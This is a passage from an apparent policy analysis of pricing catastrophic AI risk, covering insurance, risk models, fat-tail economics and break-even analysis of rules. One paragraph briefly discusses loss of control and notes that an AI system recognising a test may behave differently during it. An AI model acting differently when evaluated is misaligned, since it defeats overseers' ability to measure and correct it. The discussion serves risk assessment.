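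Terrorism insurance has been proposed as a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress set up a programme under which the government shares the largest losses. Insurers in the programme have to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In 2024, officials described a fictional attack in Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind direction, and asked insurers to estimate their losses.

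The exercise shows that underwriters can price the damage from an imaginary event when it is described precisely enough. But the officials asked what the attack would cost, not how likely it was. For AI the probability is at least as hard to estimate, and the terrorism programme is no evidence that underwriters can do it.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the writers and the underwriters work independently. This makes sense because people tend to find a detailed story more believable, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the procedure to calm some fears, since an underwriter who works through a frightening story may find that it depends on several unlikely steps. The procedure can't count the disasters that nobody has imagined, so even after writing 50 scenarios, a team doesn't know how much of the danger its list covers.

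### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their behaviour is a useful test of whether anyone can price AI losses. They already cover some of these losses. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool becomes much less accurate than it was at the start. An underwriter can test the tool before setting the premium and again after a claim, which makes this kind of loss fairly similar to the case of the faulty heaters.

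Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI-related losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

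An insurance exclusion does not show that the expected loss is high. Insurers depend on many customers whose losses occur at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. An insurer might refuse that risk even if it knew the probability exactly, because a single bad year could bankrupt it.

An insurance premium can also be far lower than the expected harm. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer has a policy that pays at most $50 million. The insurer's expected payment is $500,000 a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. An official who treated the premium as the price of the whole risk would miss almost all of the expected harm. Insurers can price failures that are small, frequent and separate, but the catastrophes that SB 53 covers don't have any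 of these features.

### Missing branches

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what is wrong with AI risk models. Murray and some of the other authors build such models, so the criticisms come partly from people who want the method to succeed.

They suggest that many current models work as lower bounds, because any model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. This is true only if the models don't overestimate the harm from the scenarios they include. The $67.9 billion figure covers only cybercrime and doesn't account for better defences, so it could be too high or too low even for cybercrime.

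Dependence between steps causes the same problem as the shared power supply. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten factors has 45. Most analysts treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

The error can be large. Suppose an attack has five stages, and experts think it equally likely that AI will be very helpful, giving attackers a 90% chance of success at each stage, or nearly useless, giving them 10%. The average chance at each stage is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 3%. But the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time in the helpful case and almost never in the other, so the correct answer is about 30%. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this error. They ask for each stage's probability given success at the stage before and a particular test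 score, and they take all the factors in each simulation from the same expert.

Experts also disagree about how the tree should be structured. If there is one way to complete a stage, with a 10% chance of working, adding two independent ways with the same chance raises the stage's chance of success to 27%. Anterola and colleagues could not settle whether some stages of a biological attack have only one way to succeed or several independent ones. If the tree's structure is wrong, more precise estimates for each branch will not correct it.

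Jackson and colleagues propose building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might produce different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much harm they prevent. An agency with a fixed safety budget could act on that ranking, but one deciding whether to impose a costly rule would still need to know the size of the damage.

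Researchers can't check a whole model against past AI catastrophes because there haven't been any, but they can test individual parts. For instance, they can measure how much better novices do on a hacking exercise when they have an AI system. Such tests would show whether the estimate for a part is badly wrong, but not whether the model leaves out a scenario.

These models handle loss of control least well, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. All nine of Murray and colleagues' scenarios have a human attacker, and it isn't clear what the number of attackers or the attempts per attacker would mean if the AI system itself were causing the harm. Cybersecurity analysts have a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, based on real attacks, but nobody has an equivalent for loss of control. Testing the parts is also harder than testing a mechanical part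 such as a pump, because an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Most of these models also estimate risk at a single point in time, but attackers, defenders and AI systems all change within months. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually updates its risk estimate while an AI system is in use. It predicts how the AI system will behave, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses any difference to revise its estimates of the risk from the AI system's data, hardware and model. It can then restrict whichever part seems responsible.

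CENTRY could detect a change that a yearly assessment would miss. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, but CENTRY does not observe the harm or its probability directly. It infers the risk from behaviour, and unexpected behaviour is not the same as harmful behaviour. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified Black applicants every day might be entirely predictable. Among their contributions, Banerjee and Raju list mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, but no comparison of CENTRY's estimates with actual harm.

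## What happens to expected loss when the worst case dominates?

When an expected-loss calculation includes an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, that catastrophe usually outweighs everything else. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Even if it is valid to multiply a price for small individual risks by a whole population, the expected loss depends on the probability officials enter.

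| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion |

The last figure is more than the United States produces in a year. The college graduates' answers to one question, asked in two formats, span a wider range than the table does.

Each result is just the chosen probability converted to dollars. Officials would get the same three figures for a licensing scheme, a reporting duty or a total ban, because the calculation includes nothing about the rule. To calculate a rule's benefit, they still have to multiply each figure by the share of the risk that the rule removes.

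Suppose a rule costs $1 billion, prevents $200 million of fraud and removes half of the catastrophic risk. If that risk is one in a million, the benefits total $1.9 billion and the rule passes. If the risk is one in ten million, the benefits total $370 million and the rule fails. Doubling the fraud figure or setting it to zero changes neither result, although it is the only part of the calculation that anyone could check against records.

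### Fat tails

Economists debated this problem in work on climate change before they applied it to AI. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman showed that for some risks the expected loss has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one. He called this result the dismal theorem.

The theorem concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat one. Adult height has a thin tail, so nobody is four metres tall, while wealth has a fat tail, and a few people own a million times the average.

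Limited data alone can produce a fat tail. Suppose an analyst knows that future changes in living standards follow a normal distribution (a bell curve with thin tails) but has to estimate its spread from a few past observations. The years observed may have been unusually calm, and the true spread would then be wider than it looks. To allow for this, the analyst averages over all the spreads that could have produced the data. The wide spreads make little difference near the centre of the averaged curve, but they supply most of the probability far from it. The averaged curve is a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails.

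| Distance from the centre, on the bad side | Normal, spread known | Student-t, estimated from five observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of spread | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 270 |
| 10 units of spread | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 3,600 |

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them restores the tail of a normal distribution. An analyst can learn a lot about ordinary years from a short record but very little about disasters, because the record contains hardly any.

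### From a fat tail to an unlimited loss

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its natural logarithm, so that C = e^Y. If Y is 0, people consume as much as they do now. If Y is −0.7, they consume about half as much, and if Y is −10, they consume about 1/22,000 as much.

An extra dollar matters more to people who have less. Economists often write its value as C^(−η), where C is consumption and η sets how quickly the value rises as consumption falls. With η = 2, the figure Weitzman uses in his examples, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Because C = e^Y, this value equals e^(−ηY).

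Weitzman then works out how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Ignoring discounting, the answer is an expected value:

Amount = the sum, over all values of Y, of (probability of Y) × e^(−ηY)

With η = 2, the second factor grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, from Y = −10 to Y = −20. In the tail of the Student-t distribution from the table, the probability falls only about 32-fold when the distance doubles, so the product is about 15 million times larger at −20 than at −10. Still worse outcomes add even more, so the sum is infinite. With a normal distribution and a spread of 1, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ over the same distance, and the sum would be finite.

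Collecting more data only moves the problem further into the tail. With enough observations, doubling the distance might cut the probability a million-fold, but the exponential factor would still grow 485 million-fold. However much data there is, the exponential factor eventually grows faster than the probability falls.

People would of course starve long before their consumption fell to 1/22,000 of today's. Weitzman therefore sets a floor, D, below which people die. He ties it to a number λ, similar to the value of a statistical life, which states how many times current consumption it is worth to avoid death. With η = 2:

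D = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

An ordinary value of a statistical life gives a λ of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks the right λ for the loss of civilisation is probably much higher. The dismal theorem is that the expected value is finite for any particular λ but grows without limit as λ rises.

In his example, people face a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. For η = 2, the largest share of their consumption they should give up to remove a probability q of such a catastrophe is:

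Share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

Weitzman sets λ at 1,000, which implies giving up 83% of all consumption. The share falls to 33% if λ is 100 and rises to 98% if λ is 10,000. He says we can at best hope to know λ to within about a factor of ten, so an economist could defend giving up either a third of consumption or most of it.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explained these conditions further in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

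One condition is that losing all consumption must be infinitely bad. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this condition, they should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, so Nordhaus suggests treating the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

The tail must also be fat enough. Nordhaus supposes that the probability of very low consumption, c, shrinks in proportion to c^k as c approaches zero, so that a small k means a fatter tail. Expected satisfaction is then finite if:

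k + 2 − η > 0

The sum is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5, so a fat tail alone isn't enough to make it infinite. But this example assumes that consumption itself is fat-tailed, while Weitzman's theorem assumes that its logarithm is, which is a much stronger assumption. It corresponds to a k of about −1, which makes the sum infinite for any η above 1. Nordhaus notes this difference, which accounts for much of the mathematical disagreement. He also examined records of past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

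His most useful objection for an impact assessment is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes may make the expected loss infinite and still have no bearing on what a government should do. The same is true of the $3.4 quadrillion, because a huge expected loss is a reason to adopt a rule only if the rule reduces it.

### Weitzman's answer

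Weitzman replied to the first version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He agreed that an analyst can easily make the infinite expected loss finite by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the result is still a large number that depends heavily on how the analyst does it. He added that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same kind of utility function. If that function can't be trusted for extreme outcomes, then neither can Nordhaus's conclusion that governments should cut emissions gradually.

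Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about the burden of proof. Nordhaus argued that the theorem applies only if several conditions hold together. Weitzman replied that gradual policy depends on an assumption too, and asked whether anyone could claim to know that the tail stays thin after allowing for everything economists don't know about the damage from extreme heat.

If a policymaker thinks each economist is equally likely to be right, Weitzman says she should lean towards the advice based on fat tails, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. He compares this with fire insurance, which you would lean towards buying if one expert said your house needed it and another said it didn't.

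Comparing a safety rule to fire insurance makes the choice look easier than it is. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy pays out if yours does. A government paying for a safety rule may know neither how likely the catastrophe is nor whether the rule would prevent it. Weitzman's argument also gives more weight to whichever expert describes the worse disaster, so someone could sway the decision by exaggerating.

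Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman called this rhetorical excess and counted only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". In his 2009 article he had suggested asking how much is known about each. Astronomers have records of orbits and past collisions, so the tail for asteroids is fairly well understood. Frontier AI has no such record, so it is closer to climate change, whose tail Weitzman considered poorly understood.

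Weitzman (2011) continued the argument in a symposium, saying he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. His basic point holds despite Nordhaus's objections, because even a finite expected loss can depend mainly on a number nobody knows. But he says that fat tails are a reason for stronger action on emissions without establishing how much stronger, and he offers no way to calculate how much more a government should spend.

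### When the calculation may be wrong

Sometimes experts calculate a probability so small that the risk seems negligible, even for a disaster that would kill everyone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that officials should not take such a figure at face value, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

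P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only part that the experts' report supplies. Suppose the report's estimate is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000.

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. For a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, this raises the expected loss from $3.4 million to $3.4 billion. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

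A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospital studies, about 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong. Even physicists who knew the stakes made serious errors. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Regulatory analysts make mistakes too, as the growth rate in California's cybercrime forecast shows.

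The weakest input is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the answer to about two in a billion, while changing it to one in ten raises the answer to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues admit there is very little basis for choosing this number. Their formula is a good reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion estimate, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

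They also consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. Their argument may itself be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million makes the overall risk about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

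### The collider estimates

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that smashing particles together at nearly the speed of light could create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

Physicists calculated that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State producing a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

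After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected estimate was smaller, but the episode showed that experts could miss an important flaw for years.

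Physicists published no probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small is useless for a decision because the argument behind it could be wrong. If the argument had a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument meant a one in a billion chance of disaster, the risk would be 1 in 10¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger.

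Ord and colleagues instead asked what would have to be true for the collider to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low and wanted more work before the experiment went ahead.

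They praised the physicists, however, for giving several arguments for safety. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that any stable ones would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. The third was that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain stars. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. If they share a mistaken theory, the chance is much higher, just as two pumps are more likely to fail together when they share a power supply.

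Allowing for error can lower a large probability, even though it raises a tiny one. Ord and colleagues point out that a small chance of error might only change 10% to 10.001%. But arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments about colliders. Suppose a 10% estimate depends on an argument that is as likely to be wrong as right, and that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is wrong. The formula then gives about 5%.

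### More than one catastrophe

Assessments usually consider one catastrophe at a time, even though a society may face several. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government can go wrong by assessing each catastrophe separately and averting every one that passes a cost-benefit test.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each will halve consumption. If η = 2, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert either one alone. They would give up 60%, not 80%, to avert both, because people who have already given up 40% feel any further sacrifice more.

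Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth doing on its own, because people would give up 40% to avert either catastrophe alone. Martin and Pindyck calculate total satisfaction as −5.00 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one, and −4.73 if it averts both. The formula gives only negative numbers here, so the one closest to zero is best, and society should avert only one catastrophe. After paying for the first, people would give up only 33% of what they have left to avert the second, less than the 35% it costs.

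In a fuller model, catastrophes happen at random and can recur. Let w be the share of consumption that averting a catastrophe is worth, and τ the share that it costs. For η = 2, Martin and Pindyck convert these into B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1. The best set of projects has the highest score:

Score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

When a society averts several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply. Suppose averting one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33.3%, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

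| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller one | 1.28 |
| The big one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The big one and one smaller one | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A government that averted the worst catastrophe first and then considered the two smaller ones would avert one of them and stop, because averting the other would lower the score. It would do better to avert both smaller ones and accept the risk of the worst. The problem disappears if η = 1, because each project can then be judged separately, but Martin and Pindyck say economists usually put η between 2 and 5.

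Most AI rules are far too cheap for their cost to matter in this way. A $1 billion rule takes about 0.003% of American output. But the benefits of AI rules can still depend on other catastrophes. In the two-catastrophe example, averting one is worth 40% of consumption if the other is still coming, and 33% if it isn't. The baseline for an AI assessment therefore needs to cover what governments will do about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

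Extinction can reverse this effect. If there is a 20% chance that something else will kill everyone first, preventing extinction from AI saves people only in the other 80% of cases.

### Capping the loss

An analyst can stop the worst case from dominating by capping the loss. Multiplying 340 million Americans by $10 million per life already caps it at $3.4 quadrillion, but someone has to choose whose lives to count. Counting all 8 billion people in the world at the same value raises the cap to $80 quadrillion, and the expected loss from a one in a million risk rises from $3.4 billion to $80 billion. Including future generations raises the cap again. A faulty heater has a natural limit, because a fire can harm only the building and the people near it. Weitzman accepts a cap when there is strong prior knowledge of this kind, but he finds no such limit for climate change.

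Another option is bounded utility, where each further increase in harm counts for less and the total never passes a fixed limit. This removes the infinity, but someone has to choose how quickly the scale levels off. Suppose officials score N deaths as N ÷ (N + 1 million), which never reaches 1. A million deaths score 0.5, and 8 billion score 0.9999. They would then slightly prefer a 50% chance that everyone dies to the certain loss of a million people. Replacing the 1 million in the formula with 1 billion reverses that choice, because the certain loss then scores 0.001 and the 50% chance scores 0.44.

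### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Officials could also ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. Weitzman calls such cut-offs arbitrary. A small fall in a risk's probability, from just above the cut-off to just below it, would reduce its counted loss from more than $3.4 billion to zero. An analyst could also keep a risk from being counted by dividing it into smaller ones. Ten separate routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of one in 2 million, would all be ignored, though together they have an expected loss of $17 billion. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on the period used, since a risk of one in 2 million a year is about one in 20,000 over a century.

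Nordhaus describes a test for whether a probability cut-off is harmless, using the example of rules about building near an earthquake fault. Planners might start by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and decide to ban building within 100 metres. They then lower the cut-off to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance hardly changes, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the size of the ban depends on which cut-off they choose.

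People often defend probability cut-offs as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify giving in to their demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 3,800 times a cut-off of one in a million.

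But a single AI rule may reduce the risk only slightly, even when the total risk is large. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1% and a reporting duty removes a ten-thousandth of it. The reduction is one in a million, worth $3.4 billion by the opening arithmetic. If the cut-off is slightly above one in a million, the benefit counts when officials apply the cut-off to the total risk but not when they apply it to the reduction. Applying it to the reduction would also exclude the benefits of a hundred similar rules assessed one by one, although together the rules might remove 1% of the risk.

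## What can an assessor do when the benefit cannot be estimated?

When officials know what a rule costs but can't estimate how much harm it prevents, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how much harm it would have to prevent to cover its cost. The US Justice Department used this method to calculate that its prison standards would break even if they spared about 1,671 people a year from abuse.

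The 2003 Circular A-4 calls the method threshold analysis and recommends it when the benefits an agency can't price are likely to matter. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way for analysts to help the president and the president's appointees, who make the final choice. An analyst needs only the cost of the rule and a price for each unit of harm.

### Reversing the British calculation

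The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology left prevented harm out of its totals for the three AI options, so each net loss is also the amount that the prevented harm would have to be worth. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. For the preferred option (a duty on existing regulators) and the central regulator, the number of deaths to prevent over ten years is:

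£351.1m ÷ £2m ≈ 176

£7,510.1m ÷ £2m ≈ 3,755

The same method works for a disaster that may never happen. At £2 million a death, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of £2 trillion. The central regulator breaks even if it lowers the chance of that disaster over the decade by:

£7,510.1m ÷ £2,000,000m ≈ 0.38 percentage points

The preferred option needs to cut the risk by only 0.018 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,700. Whether either cut is possible depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

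| Chance of the disaster over ten years with no rule | Share the preferred option must remove | Share the central regulator must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | More than all of it |
| 1% | 1.8% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 3.8% |

These figures are rough. The £2 million is not in 2019 prices, although the costs are, and the calculation discounts only the costs. If the preferred option prevented all its deaths in the tenth year, discounting them would raise the number it needs to prevent to about 248. The calculation also counts no harm except death, so a rule that reduced fraud or discrimination as well would need to prevent fewer deaths.

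The biggest simplification is assuming that all of the million dead are British. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 8,500 would be British. A government that counted only those deaths would need the central regulator to cut the probability by about 44 percentage points.

Break-even figures can also mislead when there are several options and each is compared only with doing nothing. Suppose the preferred option would prevent 1,000 deaths and the central regulator 4,000. Both would exceed their break-even figures, but the preferred option has a net gain of about £1.6 billion and the central regulator only £0.5 billion. The central regulator costs £7,159 million more, so it would have to prevent about 3,580 more deaths than the preferred option to justify the extra cost, and it prevents only 3,000 more.

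### Passports and concert halls

Governments had reason to use break-even analysis for terrorism before they did for AI, because attacks are rare, attackers adapt, and nobody can count the attacks a rule deterred.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for many of its rules. One required travellers entering by land from Canada and Mexico to carry a passport or similar document. RAND researchers Willis and LaTourrette (2008) took estimates of terrorism losses from a commercial model built for insurers. Depending on how they valued deaths and injuries, the expected loss was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and the rule would have had to cut that loss by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If the true losses were half as large, the required cut would be 14% to 26%.

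A border official might believe that document checks would cut terrorism losses by 7% but doubt they would cut them by 26%. So the decision on the rule depended on how much terrorism there would be without it, and nobody had that figure.

Sometimes the break-even figure is so extreme that an assessor doesn't need a better estimate. Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated in *Terror, Security, and Money* that, to be worth its cost, the increase in American homeland security spending after September 2001 would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010.

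A recent British case is Martyn's Law, named after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people a suicide bomber killed at the Manchester Arena in 2017. The law requires venues that can hold at least 200 people to prepare for an attack, with stricter requirements for those that can hold at least 800. The Home Office's official assessment, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), put the cost at £1,834.5 million over ten years across 178,900 premises.

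Against this, officials counted £20.4 million in benefits, all from a reduction in ordinary crime. A shop that installs cameras against terrorists will also deter some thieves, and officials estimated this effect in detail, using Neighbourhood Watch schemes as a stand-in for security guards. They put no value on reducing terrorism, because they had no evidence of how well the measures would work and thought it impossible to predict future attacks.

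They did supply what a break-even calculation needs. They valued a death from terrorism at a minimum of £3.0 million, so the law would have to prevent about 605 deaths to cover its net cost of £1,814.1 million. Terrorist attacks in the UK killed 99 people between 2005 and July 2023, or about 54 per decade. The break-even number is about eleven times that decade figure.

Martyn's Law can't pay for itself if an official counts only the deaths it might prevent, but terrorism has other costs. The assessment also describes injuries, fear and lost business. RPC's *Martyn's Law* (2023), the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on an earlier version, cites a RAND Europe estimate that terrorism cost the UK £43.7 billion between 2004 and 2016. The committee wanted officials to make clear whether that was a total or a yearly figure. If it is a total, terrorism costs about £3.6 billion a year, and the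 law would need to reduce that by only about 5% to break even.

The Home Office nevertheless judged the law to be value for money, which it defined as officials expecting the benefits, priced and unpriced, to exceed the costs. But it then argued that the law was better value than doing nothing because the law has some benefits and doing nothing has none. Any rule with any benefit would pass that test. The officials never claimed that the unpriced benefits were worth £1.8 billion, as their definition required.

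The committee rated the final assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating covers only the cost to business and the effect on small firms. In RPC's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), the committee called the cost-benefit analysis "weak" and found no evidence that the measures would reduce terrorism, particularly at the 154,600 smaller venues. It also asked whether attackers would move to less protected places, such as public streets.

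The cost estimate was also unreliable. Officials had misread survey answers about how long a risk assessment takes, treating hours as working days. Correcting this and other assumptions cut the estimated cost for large venues by more than a third.

Parliament passed the law anyway. It received Royal Assent on 3 April 2025 and comes into force at least 24 months later (Simmons & Simmons, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, 2025). The government published guidance for venues in April 2026 (Home Office factsheet, 2025, since updated). The public inquiry into the Manchester bombing had recommended such a duty, and the estimated loss of £1.8 billion did not outweigh that recommendation. Supporters of a rule against a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened would have no such inquiry to cite.

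### Who decides what is plausible?

Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, argues for break-even analysis in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He thinks it helps most when an agency can set an upper or lower bound on the benefit. If the total risk of a million-death disaster is 0.1%, the central regulator can't break even by preventing that disaster alone, even if it eliminates the whole risk. Sunstein also suggests taking bounds from harms that already have a monetary value. If a rule costs $25 million for each non-fatal injury it prevents, and the value of a statistical life is $9 million, the rule probably fails, because preventing a non-fatal injury should not be worth more than preventing a death.

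In *Breaking Bad?*, a response to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can set such bounds reliably. Agencies turn to break-even analysis only when they know too little to give a best estimate, so they may not know the highest and lowest plausible values either. Their record with unlikely disasters is also poor. Farber's examples include the failures to foresee that terrorists would fly passenger jets into buildings and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also come to treat the risk as zero.

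Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the cost. Suppose a rule costs £100 million and has a 90% chance of preventing £20 million of harm and a 10% chance of preventing £2 billion. The rule will probably not break even, but its expected benefit is £218 million, more than twice its cost. For AI catastrophes, most of the expected benefit is likely to come from the less probable outcome, as it does here.

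These objections have a common cause. An official who can't estimate a rule's benefit works out a break-even point instead, but judging whether the rule could "plausibly" reach it takes the same knowledge that was missing at the start. The central regulator's break-even point, for example, is a cut of 0.38 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing a million people this decade would find that cut easy to believe, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would find it impossible, so the calculation wouldn't change either person's opinion of the rule.

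The official also chooses the disaster. If it kills ten million people instead of one million, the required cut falls to 0.038 points.

Even so, the calculation can narrow the disagreement. People whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of fifty may still agree that a rule will reduce the risk by 1 in 5,700, and then they can support the preferred option without resolving their other differences. OMB, according to Farber, treats the break-even point as one aid in judging a rule, while Sunstein wants it to decide nearly every case where an agency can't fully quantify the effects. OMB's more modest use seems right for AI, because people will usually disagree about whether a rule would plausibly reach the break-even point.

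### Guess and update

In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (2016), Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, argue that a regulator with poor evidence should state its best guess rather than leave the benefit unquantified, and revise the guess as evidence arrives. Regulators already act on a guess whenever they decide to issue a rule, and publishing it would let others correct it.

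Suppose an agency is considering mandatory audits of AI developers. It expects auditors to find a serious fault that the developer missed in either half of audits or a tenth of them, and considers the two rates equally likely. It requires audits, and the first five find no such fault. The probability of that result is about 3% at the higher rate and 59% at the lower one. After five audits, the agency should therefore reduce the probability it assigns to the higher rate from 50% to about 5%.

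An agency can learn from audits in this way because they happen often. It could not learn in the same way how much audits reduce the risk of extinction, since a few more years of survival would fit almost any estimate. If audits find no faults, there may be none to find, or the auditors may be bad at their job. Someone also has to update the estimates, and British departments have forty overdue reviews of rules whose effects are far easier to observe.

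John Coates of Harvard Law School is much less hopeful about guesses. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), he worked through six financial rules, including higher capital requirements for banks and the Volcker rule, which limits trading by banks for their own profit. He concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable figures for rules like these, only "guesstimates", because the data were poor and causes were hard to establish. To put a monetary value on a rule that makes banks safer, an analyst has to estimate how much it lowers the chance of a financial crisis, using large economic models whose results change with their assumptions.

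Coates argues that finance is hard to analyze this way partly because it keeps changing. Banks respond to a rule by inventing new products, so figures from the last decade may not describe the next. AI changes even faster. Coates accepts that regulators should think through a rule's costs and benefits, but he fears that a number based on guesses will disguise a decision officials made for other reasons.

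Masur and Posner's advice is sound if readers keep treating the guess as a guess. They may not do so once it is part of a total. California's official total, for example, did not show how weak the 12.6% figure for prevented cybercrime was. An agency could follow the advice and still guard against this by publishing the guess next to the total, with the date when the agency will revise it.

### Counting the benefit as nothing

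Instead of guessing, an assessor can leave the benefit out. The EPA did this in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particle and ozone pollution, even though it had some of its best evidence for that harm.

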